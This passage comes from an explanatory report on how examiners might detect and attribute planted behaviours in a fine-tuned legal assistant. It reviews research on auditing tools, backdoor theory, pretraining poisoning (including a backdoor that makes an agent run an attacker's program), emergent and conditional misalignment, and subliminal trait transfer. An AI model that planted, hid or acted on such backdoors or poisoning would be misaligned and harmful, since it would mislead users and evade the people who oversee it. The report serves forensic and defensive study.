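| Activations pushed towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tool requires only a way to send the model plain text outside the usual chat format, not access to the weights, but many commercial services don't allow users to send text this way.

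Tools that read or change a model's activations helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the same milder training. On models penalized for confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

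More tools can make an investigator less effective by creating false leads. Models pushed towards honesty often described faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. In other runs, the agent had good evidence but failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger investigator might get more from the same tools.

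The agent's success depended as much on how the models were trained as on which tool it used. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had been trained on demonstrations and penalized for confessing. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the tenants' complaint. The model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this with chat alone, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But when the agent could make the model write users' messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a group to test. The tenants' examiner could have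 the suspect model and the base model each write a few thousand user messages, then compare how often the association appears. The examiner would still need to check any difference with a matched-pair test.

A court could easily misread these percentages. A run can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, so the 35.5% doesn't measure how often the agent would identify the right behaviour if it could name only one. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, and the agent would have had to list ten behaviours even for a clean model. *AuditBench* therefore gives no false positive rate for any tool, and an expert can't use it to say how often the same procedure would falsely implicate a contractor.

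### Training a model to describe itself

Newer methods have changed the ranking slightly and provided some evidence about false alarms. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to any model fine-tuned from the same base. The *AuditBench* agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

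That lead may be much smaller than it looks, because the current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its best tool. The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in some of their training data that made models invent replies from the user, so they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter has a high false positive rate. They tested it on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately. The adapter produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from those models, and in 15.8% of answers from *AuditBench* models without that behaviour. The likelihood ratio is only about two, so such a claim is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance.

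An independent test was less favourable. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used the method on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven with a planted behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The adapter scored 100% on a model that inserted French phrases into its answers and 0% on one that switched to French entirely. Changing only the settings used to plant the French-phrase behaviour reduced the score from nearly perfect to almost zero.

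When the adapter failed to reveal the planted behaviour, the models usually described a different one with confidence. Across all eight, 59% of answers named the wrong behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method reduced that share to 29%, but it requires the data used to fine-tune the model, so the tenants' examiner would need the contractor's training examples. Most of the wrong answers from the model with nothing planted also described invented behaviours. Even with the training examples, the examiner should treat a model's description of itself as a lead to test.

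Two methods from November 2026 could change the ranking again. *WaXup* (2026) reports that adapters of this kind quickly memorize the models they are trained on, which may be one reason they later describe those models' behaviours. It averages models' weights to try to make the adapters more reliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) finds planted behaviours by briefly fine-tuning the suspect model on a small fixed set of examples, without knowing the trigger. The paper does not compare this method with other auditing methods.

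### How realistic the test models are

All these rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, and they vary widely with how the models were altered. When Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles on their matched models, the oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. If that other model had learned the habit from pairs of better and worse answers, the rate was 5.6%.

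Other kinds of realism don't reliably make detection harder. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training, the oracles' accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and barely changed in four. Minder and colleagues had earlier found that such mixing made their readings much less informative. *How to train your model organism* reports that crude training can damage a model's general abilities, and that some damaged models are harder to read. Among Szablewski and colleagues' models, habits also tended to show more clearly in those that scored higher on a general knowledge exam, when researchers translated the models' activations into words.

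The same study planted three biases based on the patient. The models favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten answers that showed the bias and then questioned the model, much as the tenants' examiner starts from members' saved conversations. Across 163 models, the auditor did best on race, worse on gender and worst on age. Tools that use activations all improved results on race, but pushing activations towards honesty worsened them on age.

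Without these tools, the auditor was most successful when the models' written reasoning openly mentioned the bias. That isn't encouraging for the tenants, given how little Claude's reasoning revealed about its bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

The tenants' assistant resembles the test models in one important way, which is that a contractor fine-tuned it on a fairly narrow subject. But most test models show their planted behaviour often, while the assistant's error rate is only 9 percentage points higher for members than for other users. The wrong deadline might also be an accident, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help as much with behaviours that arose naturally.

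### From a test result to a probability

Even with good error rates, an expert can't read the probability that a model is altered directly from a test result. That probability also depends on the prior, which is how likely the model was to be altered before anyone ran the test:

P(altered, given an alarm) = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + false positive rate × (1 − prior))

As an illustration, take a test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, and imagine using it on 1,000 models.

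| | Prior of 1% | Prior of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered models | 10 | 300 |
| Altered models that the test flags | 8 | 240 |
| Clean models that the test flags | 49.5 | 35 |
| Probability that a flagged model is altered | 14% | 87% |

A prior of 1% might suit a regulator who scans public models at random. Most of the regulator's alarms would be false, even though the test is fairly accurate. A prior of 30% might suit a model with a specific complaint against it and some supporting evidence. If the examiner chose 30% because of the matched-pair test, they must not also present that test as evidence alongside the alarm, because that would count it twice.

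Uncertainty about false positives can matter more than sensitivity. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 13 clean models, too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, and with the scanner's measured sensitivity of 88%, an alarm would raise the probability of tampering from 30% to only 65%. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 5%, researchers would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm.

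Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If an examiner tries five independent methods, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one flags a clean model is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The examiner should therefore disclose every method they tried.

The calculation for a clean result is similar:

P(altered, given no alarm) = ((1 − sensitivity) × prior) / ((1 − sensitivity) × prior + (1 − false positive rate) × (1 − prior))

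The next table assumes a 30% prior and, as before, a 5% false positive rate. Its three sensitivities come from *AuditBench*, and they are generous to the tools because that paper counted one right guess in ten as a success.

| Sensitivity | Source | Probability after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22.2% | *AuditBench*, average across tools on the hardest models | 26% |
| 35.5% | *AuditBench*, chat alone | 23% |
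| 58.0% | *AuditBench*, best tool | 16% |
| 80% | Assumed | 8% |
| 95% | Assumed | 2% |

With 35.5% sensitivity, a clean result lowers the probability of harmful tuning from 30% to about 23%, so it hardly changes the case. Several clean results would lower it further if the methods failed independently, but *AuditBench* suggests that they often fail on the same models.

### What a clean result is worth to the tenants

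The company's expert therefore has to say what the test would probably have found if the association were right. An expert who searched without knowing about the association might have had almost no chance of finding harmful tuning, as in Lamerton and Roger's audits, where every fixed prompt failed when the auditor didn't have the politician's name.

A clean scan does not refute a gap found by the matched-pair test, because the scan could be correct and the gap could still have a cause outside the model's weights.

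An examiner can make a clean result much more informative by measuring the test's sensitivity to the alleged behaviour. They could fine-tune 20 copies of the public base model on legal examples like the contractor's, adding a rule to give members the wrong deadline somewhat more often. The copies should differ in how strong the rule is and how the examiner planted it. Someone else should run the test on these copies, mixed with clean fine-tunes, without knowing which are which.

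If the test caught 18 of the 20, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. A clean result on the suspect model would then lower a 30% prior to about 4%, or to about 13% if the true sensitivity were at the bottom of that interval. That would be real evidence for the contractor, but only about rules like the ones in the test copies, so the association's expert should have a say in how the examiner makes those copies.

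The examiner can also calculate how large a gap a clean matched-pair test could have missed. Suppose 400 new pairs contained 12 in which only the member got the wrong deadline and 12 in which only the other user did. The measured gap would be zero, with a 95% interval from about −2.4 to 2.4 points. That would be strong evidence against a 9-point gap, but it couldn't exclude a 2-point gap. The result would also apply only to the cues in those pairs.

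### Limits in theory

Better tools could raise these rates, but not to 100% in every case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours are undetectable by any efficient test, even one with full access to the weights. So no expert can honestly certify that a model contains nothing hidden. The proof shows what a sophisticated attacker could do, but it isn't evidence that the tenants' contractor did it.

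The picture changes if the defender has a suspicious input in hand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function, which sorts inputs into two classes, and the distribution from which inputs come.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
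4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can learn from random samples what the function's answer to the given input ought to be. They repeat this with new samples, take a majority vote and compare it with the actual answer. This works when the altered inputs are so rare that the samples seldom contain any. The best success rate that the defender can guarantee is roughly

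1 − C × d × ε

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. (It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can sort in every possible way.) The defender can always reach 50% by guessing.

For a large language model, d is probably so big that the formula gives a useful guarantee only if the changed behaviour is extremely rare. Computing power is another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently, and for some others. But under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

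The guarantee also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker chooses it, the defender may have no way to tell which of the two functions is the original. Anyone who targeted the association would have chosen the trigger deliberately, so the theorem doesn't protect the tenants. But unlike the defender in the game, their examiner can recognize a wrong answer without learning the right one from samples, because the law sets the deadline at ten days.

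*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines whether someone who has seen a backdoor operate can work out its trigger. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the answers attached to its training examples. The attacker relies on training to teach the model which inputs are triggers, so someone else with as many examples, correctly marked as triggers or not, can run the same training and learn to recognize the triggers about as well as the model did. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and resisted this reconstruction.

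If the contractor planted the wrong deadline with a few hundred letters, a few hundred accurately marked questions might be enough to work out who gets it. The theorem assumes representative examples are available, so the examiner would have to collect these questions from members' conversations and new tests. The examiner would also have to run each question many times before marking it, because members get the wrong deadline only 15% of the time.

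## Deciding whether the targeting was deliberate and who caused it

If the earlier tests agree that the suspect model's weights cause the gap between members and other users, the contractor can accept every measurement but say that nobody intended the gap. The examiner then has to compare deliberate training with the other ways a model can acquire the same behaviour.

### Six explanations for one gap

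| Explanation | How members could end up with "thirty" | Evidence that would favor it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate training | Someone wrote or ordered examples that pair membership with the wrong deadline | Written instructions, or invented letters that match nothing in the association's files |
| Side effect of other training | Hostile or careless material about tenants made the model less helpful to them in general | Members also get worse help with repairs and deposits |
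| Bias in the data | The association's old letters taught the model a deadline that was once correct | Genuine letters from before the law changed |
| Poisoning by an outsider | Someone put false text where a developer would collect it | The same text on a public website, posted by someone with no link to the contractor |
| Inheritance from the base model | The public model already treated members differently | The same gap in the base model |
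| Inheritance from a model that wrote training data | The contractor used another model's answers as examples | The same gap in that other model |

More than one of these can be true. If an outsider poisoned the base model, for example, the contractor would inherit the result.

The wrong answer of thirty days is some evidence that old letters, rather than a saboteur, caused the gap. Thirty days used to be the law, so old letters would produce exactly this mistake, whereas a saboteur could have picked fourteen or sixty. If a saboteur would pick thirty a quarter of the time, that answer is about four times more probable if old letters caused the gap than if a saboteur did. But a careful saboteur might always pick thirty because it has an innocent explanation, and the answer would then be equally probable either way.

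Genuine letters don't prove innocence either, because the contractor may have removed outdated letters from every other organization and kept only the association's. The examiner should check what happened to the other organizations' old material. If the contractor kept all of it, carelessness is a good explanation. If the contractor removed it but kept the association's letters, the contractor has to explain why.

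### Side effects of other training

A model trained on biased data learns the bias in its examples, but training can also teach a model things that none of its examples contain. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this broader misbehaviour disappeared. The purpose implied by the examples therefore seems to matter as well as the code.

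*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes broad misalignment to a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before the fine-tuning. Removing them throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without that training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If this is right, bad examples strengthen a disposition the model already has, and a contractor could do this without noticing.

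Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, even with adapters of width 1, but says its cause is still contested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. For example, some misaligned models seemed to recover quickly after good training, but most of that recovery disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length.

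A model can learn to behave badly from training examples that aren't malicious. *Position* (2026) reports on models trained on two harmless sets of preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Of their coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% counted as misaligned, compared with 4.01% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. An examiner who finds a model behaving badly therefore can't assume that someone trained it on examples of bad behaviour.

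These effects are broad, but the tenants' complaint concerns one group. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more selective effect in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts such as "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

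In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, a model trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Further training on 10,000 good conversations did not remove the problem. Training had linked bad behaviour to prompts that looked like the bad examples, although the researchers had not designed the format as a trigger.

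The contractor could have caused something similar by mixing a few hundred hostile letters from landlords' lawyers into thousands of ordinary documents. The model might then become less helpful in conversations that resembled those disputes, as members' conversations often would.

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to assess why DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code, but it thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to do so. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike's theory is that training the model to comply accidentally taught it to associate words such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. Those words in a system prompt would then make the model behave badly, which in a programming task would mean writing less secure code.

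The theory is plausible, especially given the selective effects that Dubiński and colleagues found, but CrowdStrike did not test it. A direct test would be to fine-tune a clean model on political material that contains no code, then give it the same programming tasks. If the difference in code security is as uncertain as the failed replication suggests, there is also less to explain.

The tenants' examiner can look for a side effect by running matched pairs on other subjects, such as repairs, deposits and the tone of the replies. If members get worse help with everything, the model probably has a general tendency to treat them badly. If only the deadline is wrong, the model more likely learned a specific false fact. The examiner can't tell from either result whether anyone intended the harm, because a saboteur could also cause side effects. Betley and colleagues chose to train models on insecure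 code and were surprised by what else the models learned.

### Poisoning by an outsider

An outsider can influence a model without access to the contractor's computers, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text this would take. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

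The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In the tenants' case, it is therefore believable that an outsider could slip enough letters into a large training set, and equally believable that a forgotten folder of genuine letters could have the same effect.

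Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, though they found that clean training of the original kind slowly weakened one of their backdoors. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive such stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on web text with some poisoned documents, then put them through three clean stages of further training so that they could operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make a model download and run an attacker's program whenever the user mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic".

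When poison made up 0.1% of the original text, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the average rate per attempt could have been as low as 8%. The backdoor worked equally well on file paths absent from the poisoned documents. The model had learned to respond to an organization's name in general, which is close to what the tenants allege.

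Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, produced the 92.7%, while imitation conversations that demonstrated the behaviour produced 3.2%. An examiner who searches only for fake conversations with tenants could therefore miss a web page that simply states a false deadline for the association's members.

There are reasons to doubt that an outsider did this to the tenants. The 0.1% amounts to roughly half a million short documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the success rate was 1.4%. Hu and colleagues also planted one fixed command, and they leave open whether more flexible behaviour would last as well. (A wrong deadline is fixed and short, so this last doubt applies less to the tenants than to someone who alleges a secret loyalty.)

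The attacker must also get the documents into the training text, even though developers filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attackers can feasibly do this through public discussion interfaces on other people's websites.

If an outsider poisoned the web text used to train the base model, the base model should show the gap too, unless it appears only after later training. In Hu and colleagues' models, for example, the backdoor rarely worked until the first stage of further training taught them the format of a conversation. Unrelated models trained on the same websites might also give members the wrong deadline, which would be hard to blame on the contractor. If the contractor collected the false text during its own work, the examiner should look for the web address, the collection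 date and the account that posted it. Finding the text on a public page isn't enough to clear anyone, because the contractor could have posted it there.

### Traits inherited from another model

The swap test would reveal a gap inherited from the base model. It is harder to recognize a gap inherited from a model that generated training data, because the suspect model needn't be descended from that model.

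Developers often train one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. The smaller model showed largely the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. A company that trains a model this way could pass on a flaw it never noticed. In the simplest case, the flaw is visible in the training examples. For instance, the teacher might write letters with the wrong deadline, and the contractor might not check them.

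A student model can also pick up a trait from examples that appear unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They had a teacher model with a trait, such as a liking for owls, write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. Broad misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, and no one could have found the cause by reading the numbers.

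A contractor might use this finding as a defense, but it has limits. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it also depends on the width of the adapter and disappears when training changes all the weights. The effect depends on the surrounding text as well. In one test, they trained a Qwen model, using its standard system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The student then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals when given the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% when given none, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

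*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its examples prevented nearly all of the transfer. This is compatible with Nief and colleagues' finding that the strongest single change in a narrow adapter was enough to reproduce most of the effect.

So far, researchers have mostly shown this with simple traits. According to Nature Asia, the study by Cloud and colleagues used traits such as favorite animals and trees, and more complex traits need further research. A rule that gives one association's members one deadline and everyone else another is more complex than a preference for owls. If the contractor claims the rule came from a teacher model, wrong deadlines in that model's visible answers are a much more likely source.

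The examiner can test the claim by running the matched pairs on the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so the pairs should cover more than deadlines. The examiner can also repeat the contractor's training on the same examples while updating all the model's weights. If Nief and colleagues are right, a subliminal effect should disappear, while an effect caused by wrong deadlines visible in the examples should remain.

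### Why comparing models does not reveal purpose

In reporting their result on Qwen2.5 and sensitive Chinese topics, Haselhorst and colleagues wrote that their comparison can't distinguish a behaviour that someone installed on purpose from any other effect of Qwen's later training. They therefore kept their claims about named companies narrow. The same caution seems right in the tenants' case, because nearly every explanation in the table above predicts some difference between the suspect model and a clean one.

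A model's behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone intended it, as Staeves and colleagues concluded. One reason is that developers usually try many training settings and keep whichever work best, often without knowing why, so an unusual setting is poor evidence of what they wanted. Tools that try to explain a model's answers do not yet provide reliable evidence of intent either, since nobody has evaluated them for forensic use and the uncertainty of their results is unknown.

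### Whether a sharp boundary points to design

A model's behaviour might still reveal something about the examples it was trained on. Lamerton and Roger trained their main models partly on counter-examples, meaning conversations in which the model refused to help. They also trained one model of the middle size without any counter-examples. The columns on the right show how often each model correctly withheld the planted behaviour.

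| Training | Planted behaviour appeared when intended | Withheld for a different politician | Withheld when the user lacked extreme views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With counter-examples | 69.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Without counter-examples | 77.0% | 81% | 78.0% |

The model trained without counter-examples favored other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly ones politically similar to the intended politician. It seems to have learned loyalty to a type of politician. Lamerton and Roger had to train the model on counter-examples to make the loyalty specific to one person.

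An examiner could try to infer what was in the training data from how the assistant behaves. Suppose it gives Eastside's members the wrong deadline 15% of the time, but gives it to members of a very similar association across the street only 6% of the time, the same rate as for everyone else. Such a sharp difference might mean that the training data also contained near-identical letters from the second association, paired with the correct deadline. Someone who wrote both sets of examples would almost certainly have known they were targeting Eastside.

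A court should not rely on this argument alone, because it comes from one model and one behaviour. The 19 is probably too high as well, because the AI judge was least accurate on these conversations, and Lamerton and Roger think the true count may be nearer 13. (Thirteen against none is still too large a difference to put down to chance.)

A sharp boundary can also arise innocently. If the contractor's examples include Eastside's old letters and thousands of other documents with the correct deadline, those other documents serve as counter-examples, though nobody meant them to. Dubiński and colleagues' model learned a boundary around the format of computer code in this way, from two sets of examples that had little in common.

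More training can also make a backdoor more selective. Lamerton and Roger trained a simpler backdoor that responded to a fixed sentence. It misfired on 21% of inputs without the sentence after about 1,000 training examples, but on only 1% after 16,000. The trigger matters too, since a model may distinguish a distinctive name from other names much more easily than it distinguishes a politician from a political ally.

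A blurred boundary wouldn't clear the contractor, because Lamerton and Roger planted the loyalty deliberately in both versions.

To measure how strongly the sharp boundary suggests design, the examiner could build controls by fine-tuning ten copies of the base model on the contractor's ordinary legal examples plus Eastside's genuine old letters, then testing each copy on both associations. If the copies are as selective as the suspect model, the boundary is no evidence of design. If all ten also give the wrong deadline to the association across the street, the old letters alone don't explain the suspect model's selectivity.

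Finding the counter-examples would be far better evidence than inferring them. A company testing for fairness might also write pairs of letters that differ only in the association's name, but in its pairs both associations would get the same deadline.

### Tracing the model and its training examples

Whatever the motive, the examiner also needs to establish who changed the model. The first step is to confirm which earlier model it came from and who has held it since. The size of the difference between the two models' weights is usually enough to confirm that one came from the other.

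Some developers also mark their models. Staeves and colleagues describe doing this by making a model memorize an artificial and abnormal piece of data. Suppose the contractor's models have memorized nonsense answers to ten secret questions, and an unrelated model would match any one of them by chance once in 1,000 tries. An unrelated model would then have about a 1 in 8 million chance of matching three or more. Such matches would link the suspect model to the contractor's models, but they wouldn't show who added the wrong deadline, and someone else may have trained the model again afterwards. Staeves and colleagues say that determining whether one model is a stolen copy of another still requires new methods of analysis, so an expert should expect a challenge to any lineage test.

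The examiner can use saved checkpoints to find when the change happened. If the contractor saved 64 of them, the examiner can run the matched pairs on the middle one, check for the gap, and keep halving the remaining range. Six tests are enough to narrow the change to the interval between two checkpoints, provided the gap appears once and stays. The examiner can then use the training log to find the examples the model was trained on in that interval. Those examples may not be the whole cause, because a model's answers may change only after a certain number of bad examples, and the earlier ones would fall outside the interval.

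Comparing the file the contractor delivered with the one the company ran may be the most useful way to decide who was responsible. If the delivered file has no gap, the contractor's training did not produce the wrong deadline by itself, and the examiner should look at what the company did next.

Training-data attribution tries to link a particular answer to particular examples. One family of methods estimates how much each example z pushed the model towards an answer q:

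influence(z, q) ≈ Σ η × [∇L(z) · ∇L(q)]

L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L lists how changing each weight would affect that error. The method multiplies the lists for z and q entry by entry, adds up the products, scales the result by the training step size η and repeats this at each checkpoint where the model was learning from z. If the lists are (2, 1) and (3, −1) and η is 0.01, the influence is 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05. The positive result means that learning z also made the answer q more likely. The examiner would calculate this for the answer "thirty" to a member's question and see which training examples score highest.

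This is an estimate, and it can miss examples that matter only in combination. Staeves and colleagues list predicting how data affect a model among the tasks that need new forensic techniques. Retraining gives a more direct answer. The examiner repeats the contractor's training several times with the suspicious letters unchanged, and several times with "thirty" replaced by "ten" in those letters, keeping everything else the same. If the average gap is 9 percentage points in the first set and close to zero in the second, the wrong number in the letters caused it. If the gap remains, the letters may still have contributed, because a second batch of examples might have been enough to cause the gap on its own.

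### Finding planted examples

Both methods are easier when the examiner already has a list of suspicious examples, but a training set can be too large for anyone to read. Lamerton and Roger used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for how concerning they were. The table shows how many conversations from each set it gave the highest rating.

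| Share of planted examples in the set | Conversations with the highest rating | Number of these that were planted | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were planted. Even 33% precision is useful, since a random conversation from that set had only a 3% chance of being planted. But the 33% is based on three conversations, so the true precision could be almost anything between 1% and 91%. A sample of 100 from the first set would contain about 12 planted examples, so the monitor probably missed more than half of them.

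The tenants' examiner would find this method harder to use. Lamerton and Roger's planted conversations encouraged political violence, which is easier to spot than a wrong deadline in a polite letter. Sampling can also miss planted examples when they are rare. If 300 of the contractor's 50,000 examples carried the wrong deadline, a random sample of 100 would have a 55% chance of containing none of them. The examiner should instead search the whole set for the association's name, its stock phrases and every mention of an appeal deadline, and have a monitor check each deadline against the law. This would still miss a subliminal effect, which leaves nothing suspicious in the text.

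Once the examiner has found the examples, ordinary records such as access logs, file histories and payments can show where they came from. Staeves and colleagues think established techniques can determine the source of the data and who was accountable. If another model generated the letters, the prompt may survive.

An access log identifies an account, but the examiner needs more evidence to identify the person using it. Suppose a file of 300 letters came from an employee's account at 11:40 one night. A message from the same employee the next morning, asking whether "the Eastside batch" had worked, would be much stronger evidence against the employee than the log. An email from a supplier apologizing for sending out-of-date letters would suggest a mistake. Deletion logs or expired backups may also show whether a missing file disappeared on schedule or the day after the association complained.

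### What investigators had in the Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a useful comparison because its cars also behaved differently under particular conditions. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognized official emissions tests. The software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully only during tests, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

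Road tests had exposed the difference, much as matched pairs would for the tenants, but the difference alone might have had a technical explanation. The software made such an explanation much harder to believe. Computer scientists who later took it apart found that it compared the distance driven over time with stored curves that matched official test cycles, and there is little innocent reason to put those curves in engine software.

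The rest of the evidence came from company records. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, it admitted that supervisors had arranged for software to cheat the tests after realizing they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American emissions limits and attract enough customers. It also admitted that employees had destroyed documents once they expected an investigation.

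The tenants' examiner has no equivalent of the stored curves, because nobody can read "if the user is a member, answer thirty" in a model's weights. The closest equivalent would be a prompt or short program that someone used to make the training examples. An instruction to write 300 letters in which Eastside's members have thirty days to appeal would be as readable as Volkswagen's code, and the file history might show who wrote it. If the examiner finds only genuine old letters, and control models trained on them reproduce the gap, an accident is the better explanation. The association would then do better with a legal claim that doesn't require intent.

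## Getting the evidence and having a court accept it

Apart from the matched-pair test, nearly every test of the assistant needs files that the company or the contractor holds. If they refuse to hand over the files, the association has to persuade a court to compel them, and then to admit its expert's findings.

### Making the owner open the model

During discovery in a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, provided the burden is proportionate to the case. The association can demand the weights from the company, and it can subpoena the contractor without suing it. But the association will usually get discovery only if its complaint contains enough facts to make the claim plausible. The results of 400 matched pairs would probably be enough, though a statement that the assistant seems biased might not be.

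The company will say that its weights are a trade secret. This objection doesn't always succeed, because a judge can issue a protective order limiting who sees the material and what they do with it. Disputes over DNA software suggest the outcome is hard to predict. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* compares three cases in which defendants wanted the source code of programs that interpret difficult DNA samples. Courts in Pennsylvania (2012) and California (2015) declined to make the developers produce it, but a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order in State v. Pickett (2021). All three were criminal cases, and civil discovery in the United States is generally broader, so the association's chances may be better than these cases suggest.

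As a compromise in one copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers and experts for a group of authors could inspect the training data at OpenAI's offices, on a computer with no internet connection. In a separate case, the New York Times's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased the lawyers' search results from one of the inspection machines, apparently by accident. The tenants' examiner should therefore insist on keeping a copy of all results.

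A locked room with a screen is adequate for reading documents but not for examining weights. The court's order should allow the examiner to:

- run the suspect model and the base model with the examiner's own software, on chips powerful enough for both;
- record and edit activations;
- fine-tune control copies of the base model;
- take away measurements, though not the weights, after a neutral person has checked them for trade secrets;
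- keep the test questions from the company until the examiner has finished.

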